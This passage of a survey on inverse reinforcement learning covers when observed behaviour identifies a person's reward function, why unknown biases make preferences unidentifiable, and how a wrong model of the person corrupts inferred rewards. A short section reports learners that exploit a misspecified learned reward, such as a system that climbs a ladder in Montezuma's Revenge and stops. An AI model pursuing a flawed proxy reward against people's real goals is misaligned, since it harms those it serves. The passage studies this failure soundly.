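Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into an easily checked condition. With |S| states, the reward function is unique up to a constant exactly when 2|S| − 1 of the equations' left-hand sides are linearly independent. All 100 of their randomly generated environments with 18 states met this condition, with 35 independent left-hand sides. On a grid of 100 squares, they recovered the rewards in one experiment by changing how often moves went astray, and in another by changing only the discount factor.

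Some preferences stay hidden no matter how many environments the observer tries. The woman can't affect the weather, so if she likes sunshine, it adds the same amount to the value of all her options. Rolland and colleagues prove that any such variable, one that changes independently of what the person does, prevents the observer from fully identifying the reward function. Full identification is often unnecessary. In their simulated grid with wind, four experts who faced different wind patterns provided enough information to act optimally under any other pattern. But a travel agent choosing the woman's holiday would need to know whether she likes sunshine.

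A deadline can also help, because people behave differently as time runs out. Cao and colleagues show that one environment can be enough to identify the reward function if the function stays the same until a known deadline and the observer knows what each final state is worth. The person must also be able to vary how long she spends in each state. If she has to step left or right every time in a corridor, she lands on an even-numbered square every second step, so the observer can't tell whether she likes even numbers unless she is also allowed to stand still. The observer also has to watch many trips, because the person may act differently in the same place with ten steps left than with two.

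All these methods require the observer to know the dynamics and discount factor in each environment. Cao and colleagues warn that when two environments are too similar in their effects, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the rewards. Rare actions make this worse, because mistaking a probability of 1 in 1,000 for 1 in 500 changes its logarithm as much as mistaking 40% for 80%, and takes far more observations to avoid.

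An experimenter who can design the environments needs few of them. In Amin and Singh's method, the experimenter first offers choices between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. They then offer a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between those two, adjusting the odds until the person is indifferent. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required. But the method requires the experimenter to be able to send the person from any state to any other, which no real experimenter can do.

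Amin and Singh also tested a more realistic experimenter who could only move the walls of a maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even the best result from a single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square. They propose choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, and prove that this needs only a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible plan.

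### Learning over many tasks

Changing what a person is asked to do can be easier than changing the world around them. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) splits a person's reward function into a lasting part, which the learner doesn't know, and a part for the current task, which it does. A driver parking a car wants to get into the space, but also wants to avoid boxing in the neighbouring cars. The second preference applies on every trip, though people may not think to mention it.

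If the learner can set the tasks, it can offer a bonus for staying in each state and see whether the person stays or leaves. Each answer halves the range of possible rewards for that state. When the rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find them all to within 0.01, however many states there are. But each demonstration has to show what the person would do in every state, so with 1,000 states, one demonstration requires 1,000 choices.

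If the tasks simply arise, the learner may never find out the lasting part. Someone who parks in the same empty car park every day reveals nothing about how they treat neighbours. But the learner can copy what they do there without error, so its ignorance matters only when the task changes. Amin and colleagues therefore count mistakes, meaning tasks in which the learner's plan is worse than the best one by more than a tolerance ε. For d unknown rewards, their algorithm makes at most

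2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

mistakes. With ten unknown rewards and a tolerance of 0.1, this allows about 1,065. They also prove that in the worst case any algorithm must make a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to d.

The person has to check every plan and demonstrate a better one after each mistake. If they show only a single route each time, instead of a full policy, the guarantee is even weaker. This may be acceptable for a system that proposes plans before acting on them, but it is less acceptable for one that acts first, such as a car that boxes in its owner's neighbours before learning that it shouldn't.

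### Combining several people, or assuming more

Different people can supply the different environments. A driver and a pedestrian going to the same station face different dynamics, and a patient and an impatient traveller have different discount factors. If two such people share a reward function, their combined behaviour can determine it even when neither person's behaviour does so alone. If the pedestrian enjoys the view from the bridge and the driver doesn't, Cao and colleagues' equations will usually have no solution. Errors in the estimated policies can have the same effect, so the lack of a solution isn't a reliable sign that the two people's rewards differ.

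The observer can also restrict the possible rewards in advance. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm with 400 states, in which productivity varies independently of the firm's decisions. Two environments gave only 552 of the 799 independent equations needed. Once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, existing capital and investment), the data determined it exactly. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead assumes that the reward function has a simple structure, such as being zero almost everywhere. Such assumptions are easy to make, but a wrong one can give a single, precise and incorrect answer.

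To avoid comparing different people, Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person adapt as their environment changes. The woman's walks before and after the builders arrive would then come from two environments. This requires her goal to stay the same. If the barrier also made her give up on the station and go for lunch, the observer would be combining evidence about two different goals.

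## When it is unknown how rational the person is

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting the work to take two weeks, and still misses it. The student may have wanted to finish early and underestimated the work, as people usually do, or may have wanted to finish even later and overestimated it. An observer who doesn't know which mistakes the student tends to make can't tell which outcome the student wanted.

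Watching someone in a second environment helps only an observer who already knows the person's planner, meaning how they turn what they want into actions. Otherwise, the observer must infer both the planner and what the person wants from their actions alone.

A bias the observer knows about, like random mistakes, can make behaviour reveal more about a person's preferences. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whatever the two rewards within reach are worth, while an overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one, which shows which reward they prefer. Preferences become harder to infer when the observer doesn't know the bias.

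### Any reward function can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a pair (p, R). R is the reward function and p is the planner, including all of the person's biases, so their policy π is

π = p(R)

They then make the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming that the observer knows the environment and the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. A pair is *compatible* with the policy if p(R) = π, and the observer has to pick the right pair from all the compatible ones.

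Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function unless the observer assumes something about the planner.

Suppose a customer in a café orders tea when the only other choice is coffee.

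| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What a helper should bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the higher reward | 1 | −1 | Tea |
| Anti-rational: picks the lower reward | −1 | 1 | Coffee |
| Indifferent: orders tea whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Indifferent: orders tea whatever the rewards | −1 | 1 | Coffee |

The anti-rational customer in the last row is implausible, but ordinary people do sometimes choose what they don't prefer. A customer who prefers coffee may order tea out of habit, or because everyone else at the table did.

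If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the most a waiter can lose by bringing the wrong drink is 2. A waiter who always brings tea loses 2 if the customer prefers coffee as strongly as possible. Tossing a coin to choose the drink limits the average loss to 1, and no other method has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show more generally that, whatever a helper does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

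The choice between rival accounts of a person matters to a helper even when they predict the same behaviour, because the helper acts on the reward function and not only on the prediction. Scientists often don't need to choose between theories that make the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires. An engineer could use either theory to calculate an orbit. A reader's comment below that essay gives two cases where the choice matters for people. Someone who drinks coffee every morning might prefer to drink less but be unable to wake up without it. By similar reasoning, a machine could conclude that people want heroin and that not trying it is their mistake, since those who do try it act as if they want it.

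### Why more situations don't help

The waiter could learn a lot from changing the menu if it were known that the customer was rational. Suppose a rational customer's rewards for tea, coffee and water are 1, 0 and −1. This customer orders tea when it is available and coffee when it isn't. An anti-rational customer with rewards of −1, 0 and 1 picks the drink with the lowest reward, and so makes the same choices. The waiter can't tell the two customers apart with any menu.

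The same is true of any planner. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reverse of a planner, −p, as the one that does with R what p would do with −R. It follows that

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

This equation does not depend on the environment. Amin and Singh could narrow down a reward function by changing the walls of a maze because they assumed that the person acts optimally in every maze. That assumption rules out the reversed planner.

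*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a related result about records of past behaviour. If two possible worlds would produce the same kind of record but call for different actions, any procedure that uses only the record must choose wrongly at least half the time in one of them. A longer record of the same kind doesn't help. The paper adds that interventions, reliable statements of preference or justified restrictions on the possible worlds can distinguish the two worlds. But an intervention works only if the rival explanations predict different responses to it, and the tea drinker and the reversed tea drinker respond identically to everything.

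The same difficulty arises when someone appears to change goals. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses a different button. The agent may always have wanted to press the first button before the switch and the second one after it. Or it may have wanted to press only the first, and the switch interfered with its planner. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a similar analysis to advertising. If someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advert, the advert either changed what they want or made them act against what they still want, and their purchases are consistent with either explanation.

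An observer who assumes that a person is rational may still be unable to predict what they will do in a new situation, because people also act on their beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works in ordinary patients. The observer knows that the system is trying to maximise recovery. The system then has to treat a new group of patients, who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level.

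Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs about cause and effect that agree on everything observed so far. Under one, the first treatment would help 20% of the new patients and the second would help 80%. Under the other, the first would help 80% and the second 40%. An observer therefore can't tell which treatment the system will choose. Observers can sometimes rule out a choice, and this is more likely when the new condition was already common in the old data.

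### Does a preference for simple explanations help?

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, doesn't justify dismissing the reversed tea drinker as contrived, even though most people would do so and the principle seems to support them. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both, known as Kolmogorov complexity.

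The argument starts from the simplest compatible pair of planner and reward function. Adding a short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", to the program that generates this pair makes it produce the policy. So the policy can't be much more complex than the simplest pair.

A few more short instructions turn the policy into any of three *degenerate* pairs, which fit the behaviour but tell a helper nothing useful:

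- an indifferent planner that follows the policy, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each action the policy takes and 0 for every other;
- the reverse of that planner, with the reverse of that reward function.

Each is therefore only slightly more complex than the simplest pair. Reversing both halves of a sensible pair also takes only a short instruction, so a person's real reward function and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

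All of this depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the correct pair and every other pair needs a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which the few operations they use are short, and acknowledge that defining one is an open problem. They also consider penalising programs that run slowly, but this wouldn't rule out the indifferent planner, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself.

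"About equally simple" may not be close enough for Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so a sensible pair 20 bits shorter than a degenerate one would be about a million times as probable. Their argument therefore also needs the sensible pair to be more complex than the degenerate ones, which they conjecture but do not prove.

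They give several reasons for this. A sensible pair has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad each one is. In experiments on *anchoring*, people offered different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a sensible pair would have to include that difference. People also disagree about what is rational. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some participants in a study of risky choices changed their minds about the rational answer after hearing arguments. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple rule without finding one.

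These reasons make it likely that the sensible pair is complicated, but they don't establish that it is more complicated than the shortest description of human behaviour, which is complicated too. If the brain contains something like a reward function and something like a planner, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might also contain them, and a search for short programs would then find the sensible pair before the degenerate ones. Nobody has shown that this would happen, and even if it did, somebody would still have to identify which part of the program represents what the person wants.

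Two works question the appeal to simplicity on other grounds. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) finds no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and asks instead whether choosing the simplest one leads to good decisions. An elegant explanation of a customer's behaviour doesn't help a waiter if it leads him to bring the wrong drink. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) uses Occam's razor to remove the fixed reward function. It proposes that people act by completing patterns from memory, social context and identity, and that behaving rationally is one of the norms they learn. This resembles the indifferent planner. The theory might predict the customer's order very well, but it gives a helper no fixed ranking of drinks to work from.

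### Assumptions from outside

People regularly judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are plausible or what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could learn these from behaviour alone. They compare this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is the case do not imply what ought to be the case.

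One obvious assumption is that people generally do better than chance at getting what they want. This rules out the reversed tea drinker, but a weak version may not let an observer infer much else. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies someone who is still learning how to act. If the observer assumes only that this person will eventually do about as well on average as the best fixed policy, the observer can infer the person's preferred action in each state but, in general, nothing about how they rank the other actions. Assuming that the person is Boltzmann-rational gives guarantees about the whole reward function, which depend on how often the person visits each state. But the paper points out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every action, which no learner does.

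An observer who assumes that a person is somewhat rational can infer many of her values from a few known ones. In an example from *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), an observer sees Miriam getting a flu jab and infers that she values being vaccinated, and therefore that she values not having flu, without needing to see her avoid somebody with flu. These inferences still depend on the assumption of rationality, because a Miriam who wanted flu but chose her means badly would also get the jab.

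In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (2019), Stuart Armstrong responded to a reader's objection that even if simplicity can't separate the two mathematical pairs, it might still separate a physical person who competently pursues a good outcome from one who incompetently pursues a bad one. Armstrong replied that a person's preferences are an interpretation that others choose to make, not a fact about the person. That reply goes further than the theorem, which shows only that the policy doesn't determine which interpretation is right. Facts about how the person produces the policy might still favour one interpretation.

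### Learning biases from tasks with known rewards

If an observer already knows what people want in some tasks, it can learn their biases from those tasks and correct for them in others. Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated people in 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some simulated people acted optimally. Others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or tempted by nearby rewards, and each type also had a version that made random errors.

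Shah and colleagues gave the learner 8,000 demonstrations. In one version, they also gave it the rewards for 7,000 of them. The learner trained a neural network to imitate how the person planned, then used the network to infer the other 1,000 reward functions. In another version, the learner was given no rewards, but started with a network trained to plan almost optimally and adjusted it to fit the person's behaviour. They measured how much of the maximum true reward a perfect planner would collect if it followed the inferred reward function.

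| What the learner assumed | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Known rewards in 7,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| A planner that starts near optimal | 86.4% |
| A Boltzmann-rational person | 79.7% |
| An optimal person | 67.0% |
| Only that the person plans the same way in every task | 2.6% |

The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. The network and the reward function together fitted the behaviour, but the reward function alone was almost worthless.

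Learning the bias did better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network was an inaccurate planner. For an optimal person, replacing the network with an exact planning formula raised the score from about 87% to 98.1%, a larger gain than learning the bias gave over assuming Boltzmann rationality. But when the same person made random errors, the exact formula scored only 8.7%.

Shah told Daniel Filan in a podcast interview that he had expected known rewards to help much more than they did, and that he was not convinced the paper would matter for aligning very capable AI. The method also assumes that people have the same biases in every task. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption because people use different rules of thumb for different kinds of problem.

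The observer still has to find tasks in which it knows what people want. Rawat and Rust give the example of a player serving in a game, where a win is worth 1 to the player and a loss 0. With that reward fixed and some restrictions on what the player might believe, economists can infer the player's beliefs from the serves. Filan suggests paying people in lottery tickets, since two tickets give twice the chance of winning and so should be worth twice as much as one. Both methods also make normative assumptions. The server might be losing on purpose, and someone who misjudges small probabilities may not value two tickets twice as much as one.

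### Speech, reactions and the inside of the head

The customer might sip the tea and say, "I should have had coffee." Most people would take this as evidence of a mistake. An observer with no assumptions about speech would treat the remark as one more action to explain, because the customer may regret the tea or may be making a polite excuse for not finishing it.

*Normative assumptions* considers training a machine to recognise lies and biased statements, but notes that the labels would have to come from people, who can also be biased or dishonest. It suggests teaching the machine to recognise important emotions and the stories people tell about themselves before it interprets what they say.

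The essay illustrates this with three versions of the anchoring experiment. In the first, people pay more after hearing a high random number. In the second, they pay more to a seller who compliments them than to one who insults them. In the third, they do the same knowing that the exchange will be broadcast to the world. The essay classes the first as a bias, the third as perfectly rational, and the second as somewhere in between. The versions differ in whether people think the influence should matter, but the choices look alike in all three and don't show this difference.

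Comparing what people do with what they approve of may reduce the number of assumptions needed. Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong (2020) in *Learning human preferences*, suggests that a person's preferences stay the same whether they are acting or judging, but many of their biases change. For example, people are less impatient when they state preferences than when they act on them, so the difference is probably bias. But a bias that affects actions and judgements equally would look like a preference, and Martin expects a learner would still need some labelled examples.

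Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether they could influence people to express preferences in the way a learner's model expects. Such influence could make people's answers easier to interpret, but the model's designer would still have to decide that these answers are the ones that reflect what people want.

Knowing how a mind works can help distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat. Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win the money and believe, based on the cards, that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, based on his confidence, that he has a stronger hand. If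 Alice were a computer program, reading her code might show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This works only if the names in the code mean what they appear to mean, and brains don't come with such labels.

Armstrong describes an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility, both consistent with the theorem. In the optimistic one, a few labelled examples, such as "anchoring is a bias", teach a machine roughly what a preference is. It can then learn far more about what people want from psychology papers and novels. In the pessimistic one, preferences and biases share so much of the brain's machinery that a few examples don't separate them. Moral feelings about purity, for instance, reuse part of the emotion of disgust. The machine would then treat psychology papers only as more examples of human behaviour.

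### Unlimited data and computing power

Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion in 2015 with an argument that doesn't involve reversed planners or program length. Christiano imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem, but considers it wide open.

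A machine that has the table of what the person does in each situation can imitate the person perfectly, mistakes included. To make better decisions than the person, which is the aim of ambitious value learning, it also needs a model of those mistakes. Christiano expects such a model to be about as hard to write down as a complete model of human behaviour, because people are not rational agents with some random error added. A principled answer to what the brain is optimising might well be reproductive success rather than the values the machine is meant to learn.

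Training a model to predict behaviour more accurately doesn't solve this, because two models of human error can predict the same behaviour while disagreeing about which parts of it are errors. Shah and colleagues also tested how well each method predicted an optimal person's moves in new mazes, where several moves were often equally good. The version with almost no assumptions predicted 72.4% of the moves, more than any other method, but the reward function it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward. The exact planner predicted only 25.7% of the moves, but its reward function earned 98.1%.

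*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) applies a similar distinction to training language models on people's choices between answers. This training can produce useful behaviour, but the learned reward function isn't a measure of people's welfare unless there is a separate reason to interpret it as one.

Christiano accepts that simple models of error work in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people are approximately rational. Error is harder to model in a task such as designing a city. A machine that copied the city's planners would repeat their mistakes. To correct those mistakes, it would need to know whether a preference for wide roads was one of them. Even if the planners had more information and more time to reconsider, somebody would still have to decide which of their later judgements were improvements.

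## Errors from a wrong model of the person

An observer's model of how people turn wants into actions is *misspecified* if it is wrong about the person observed. Call the observer's model f and the process the person really follows g. A person with the reward function R* behaves according to g(R*), and the observer looks for a reward function R̂ that would produce the same behaviour under f:

f(R̂) = g(R*)

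If f and g are the same, R̂ can differ from R* only in ways that the behaviour leaves open. When they differ, fitting R̂ to the behaviour compensates for the difference, so a mistake about how the person acts becomes a mistake about what they want.

### Actions, information and plans

The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe three things an observer can get wrong: which actions the person could have taken, what the person knew, and how far ahead they were planning.

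Suppose a woman climbs the stairs to her office every morning because the lift needs a key card she doesn't have. The observer thinks she could take the lift, and initially assumes that climbing has a utility 2 lower for her than riding. With β = 1, she would take the lift on 88% of mornings, and the chance of her climbing ten mornings in a row would be less than one in a billion. The observer therefore concludes that she likes stairs, and a helper might find her a fifth-floor flat in a building with no lift.

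It can also be unclear what counts as an action. In one of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, somebody attacks an airline pilot, who hits back by reflex. Software that labels actions in videos might record the blow as a choice, and the observer would then treat it as evidence of the pilot's values. More video wouldn't correct this error, because video doesn't show the mental processes behind the blow.

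An observer's mistakes about what a person knows or remembers have a similar effect. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew this has to find another reason for the trip, such as a love of walking. If someone keeps forgetting a password, an observer who assumes they remember it may conclude that they want to reset it.

When a person's plan lasts longer than the record of their behaviour, an observer can mistake a step in the plan for the goal. A website's log may show a student reading course notes most evenings, but not the exam the student passes or the internship that follows. From the log alone, the student seems to enjoy reading course notes. Many records also sample different people at different times, so they don't show how each person changed. If polls show a candidate gaining two points after a speech, 2% of voters may have switched to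 the candidate, or 6% may have switched to them and 4% away.

An observer who gets all of this right can still misread someone who gives too much weight to the present. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the task lowers her utility by 1, and finishing later is very slightly worse. A perfectly rational Alice would do it on the first day or never.

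Suppose instead that Alice is a *hyperbolic discounter*, who in this case divides any cost or reward d days away by 1 + d. The paper will bring her a reward of 10 five days after she does the work. Working today is worth −1 + 10/6, or about 0.67, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 10/7, or about 0.93. So each day she plans to work tomorrow, until the last day, when she has to choose between working now and not at all.

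Steinhardt and Evans ran two versions of Bayesian IRL on the example of Alice, who puts off work on a paper until the last day. The first version assumed that she was rational apart from random errors. After six days, it gave a very high probability that the paper wasn't worth the work to her. When she finally did the work, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because under this model only a very erratic person would behave that way. The second version allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

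### Why accurate predictions don't reveal the error

A wrong model of a person can predict their behaviour very well. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks they enjoy boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. Another observer understands the goal but wrongly expects them to take two days off, so predicts only 98. Choosing between the models by accuracy would favour the first observer, who is wrong about what the person wants. The mistake would become obvious if a shortcut to the goal appeared on day 50, because the person would take it and the first observer would expect them to ignore it.

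Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour is more detailed than this example. The way a student studies might show that they are preparing for something, so a correct model should predict those details better. They reply that this has not always held. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, but language models built on trees predicted text worse than models that treated it as a sequence of words. They suggest focusing on the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as what the person does on day 100. But an observer who doesn't know the goal may not know which predictions those are.

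### Which mistakes are harmless

Some wrong models still lead to a useful reward function. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which ones do when the observer has unlimited data. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will identify the best policies as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often.

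For example, a customer orders tea 80% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin between coffee and water, despite preferring coffee to water. The observer correctly infers that tea is the favourite, but wrongly infers that coffee and water are equally good. Alice doesn't meet the condition, because on most days she takes the worse action.

Ranking all policies correctly is harder, because the observer's model of the person must be right about everything except β. With unlimited data, a wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards. With only a few observed steps, as in the corridor, it can still make the observer far too confident. If the observer assumes that people always act optimally, that model must be exactly right.

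Skalse and Abate also found that the observer needs exactly the right discount factor and transition function to be sure of identifying the best policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that a small error in either may lead to a dissimilar reward function, though they had earlier presumed it would lead to a similar one.

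On their distance scale from 0 to 1, unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. The observer's model f is *ε-robust* to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

- whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε;
- whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε;
- f can produce every policy that g can;
- f and g are different.

The first condition limits the observer's error to ε. The second requires the same limit when the model is correct, and the third ensures that the observer never sees behaviour the model can't explain. Skalse and Abate prove that when actions affect what happens next, the standard models aren't ε-robust for any ε below 0.5 if the observer has the wrong discount factor, however small the mistake. The same is true of a wrong transition function.

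For example, the woman can take a bus straight to the station, which is worth 0 to her, or walk there in two steps over a bridge. She gets 1 for reaching the bridge, because she likes the view, and nothing for the rest of the walk. Her discount factor is 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.89. Both reward functions in the table then fit her behaviour equally well.

| Reward function | Home to bridge | Bridge to station | Value of walking, γ = 0.89 | Value of walking, γ = 0.9 |
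|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| False | 179 | −200 | 179 − 178 = 1 | 179 − 180 = −1 |

If the observer settles on the false one, a helper who uses it with her real discount factor will recommend the bus. A helper who uses it with the incorrect discount factor of 0.89 will recommend the walk, because the two mistakes cancel out.

The false function adds 0.89x to the first step and subtracts x from the second, with x = 200. This changes the value of walking by (0.89 − 0.9)x, so a smaller error in the discount factor can have the same effect if x is larger. As with the altered rewards for crossing the ice, a sensible prior would make such large rewards very improbable. If the observer knew that no reward was bigger than 10, an error of 0.01 could change the value of the walk by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions in this way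 might avoid some of their results, but the restriction must not exclude the true reward function.

A badly wrong transition function can cause a reversal with much smaller rewards. Skalse and Abate imagine a slippery grid on which someone who tries to step right is equally likely to land directly right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose she gets −1 for moving directly right and 2 for either diagonal. Trying to step right then gives her an average reward of (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. An observer who thinks she always lands where she aims will conclude that she gets 1 for moving directly right. A helper relying on that conclusion would keep moving her directly right where the grid isn't slippery, which she dislikes. Anyone who recorded where she landed would soon notice slips this frequent, but a small error in their probability would take much longer to find.

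### Confusing reward with value

Some errors in a learned reward function lead to the worst possible behaviour. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study learners that confuse the reward of a state with its value, which includes the rewards the person expects to come later. For example, someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and eat them to stay healthy. A helper should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

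Their main example has three states. An ordinary state has a reward of 0, a tedious state on the way to the goal has a reward of −1, and the goal has a large reward, say 200. After reaching the goal, an agent returns to the ordinary state and takes, say, 98 steps on average to leave it. The best policy is to keep repeating this cycle, which earns 199 every 100 steps, or about 2 per step.

Suppose the learned reward function is correct except that it assigns the tedious state a reward of 10, because that state leads to the goal. Under this function, the cycle earns 210 every 100 steps, or 2.1 per step, but staying in the tedious state earns 10 per step. An agent that maximises the learned reward will therefore stay there forever, and its true reward will be −1 per step, the lowest of any policy.

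Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a small fixed proportion of value into the reward has this effect, if the goal's reward is large enough and the ordinary state is hard enough to leave. This mistake lets an agent in the tedious state collect the extra reward at every step, whereas potential shaping subtracts whatever it adds.

This confusion can arise from a wrong model of how people choose. In a common way of training AI systems, people compare two short clips of behaviour, and the learner assumes they consider only the rewards within each clip. But people also care about where a clip ends. Marklund and colleagues prove that if they do, and they compare enough pairs of single steps, the learner will infer the value of each state instead of its reward, up to an added constant.

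In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes a system trained on people's choices between clips of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, but the system climbed to the top of the ladder and stopped there. Marklund and Van Roy propose a choice model that adds the value of the final state to the rewards in each clip, so that a learner can estimate reward and value separately. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to occur in realistic environments where high rewards are rare and the steps towards them are easy to repeat, but their proof that slight confusion between reward and value is enough to cause it covers only the three-state example.

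### Watching someone who is still learning

People who don't yet know how to get what they want can reveal more about their preferences than people who do. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) shows this with simulated people. In its simplest example, one action leads to an apple and the other to a banana, but with probability ε the outcomes are swapped. An observer sees two choices and their outcomes and tries to infer which fruit the person prefers. An experienced person already knows the odds, while a learner starts with no opinion about either action and learns from the results.

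When ε = 0.5, the actions make no difference to the outcome, so the experienced person chooses at random and reveals nothing about their preferences. The learner's first choice reveals nothing either, but a learner who gets an apple and then repeats the action probably likes apples. When ε is small, the experienced person reveals more than the learner, because even their first choice depends on which fruit they like.

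Demonstrations from a learner can also resolve some of the ambiguity that potential shaping creates. Giles and Chan built a small environment with four shaped reward functions that all lead an experienced person to behave the same way. After 500 demonstrations by an experienced person, the observer still couldn't tell the four apart. With β = 5, the observer could identify the right one almost with certainty from the learner's demonstrations.

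The next experiment used a five-by-five grid with 25 possible reward functions, so a random guess had a 4% chance of being right. The learner's behaviour revealed more about the reward function than the experienced person's when both were erratic (β = 2), but less when both were reliable (β = 10). The learner's advantage depended on the observer knowing that the person was learning. When the observer mistook an erratic learner for an experienced person, it gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4% after 181 demonstrations.

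Mistakes about how the person learned usually did less harm. For one type of learner, the observer assigned the true reward function a probability of at least 20% under a wide range of wrong assumptions about the learning rule. Mistaking a learner for an experienced person did the most damage in the earliest demonstrations, which supports the common approach of letting people practise before recording them. But Giles and Chan did not test real people, and their observer was always given the correct β.

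Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, developed a method for inferring a learner's reward function from its actions as it improves. They group consecutive demonstrations and treat each group as if it came from a single policy. The method requires the learner to improve in small steps of a known size, using a known type of update, and the observer to see every state and action.

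Almost all the other models assume the person's policy is stationary. Skalse and Abate's theorems do too, since both f and g turn a reward function into one fixed policy. The models of learners let the policy change but still assume a fixed reward function. Sivakumar and colleagues also require the policy to change slowly.

A goal switch can violate both assumptions. When the woman turns round near the station because she would rather have lunch, her behaviour changes from one step to the next, even though she may not have learned anything new about the station or the café. An observer who uses one of these models and defines the state as only her position still has to fit a single reward function to the whole walk.

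## What happens when one goal is assumed and there were two

A woman in the middle of the corridor takes three steps right, towards the station. She then changes her mind and takes three steps left, towards the café. Suppose an observer assumes that she has one goal throughout, with β = 1 and both destinations equally likely at the start. After the three steps right, the observer gives a probability of 0.998 that she is going to the station, as before. Each step left then cancels one step right, so the probability falls to 0.98, then 0.88, then 0.50.

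The observer is therefore undecided about someone who has just taken three steps in a row towards the café. The delay is longer if she walks further before turning. If she had taken ten steps to the right before she turned, she would have to take ten steps to the left before the belief fell to 0.50.

Some recent methods still assume that a person has only one goal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) assumes that people make no mistakes and don't change task during the interaction, and leaves goal changes to future work.

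### Letting the goal change

The observer can allow for a change of mind by assuming a switch probability σ, the chance that her goal changes between one action and the next. If b is the belief in the station after one step, the belief just before the next step is

b′ = (1 − σ)b + σ(1 − b)

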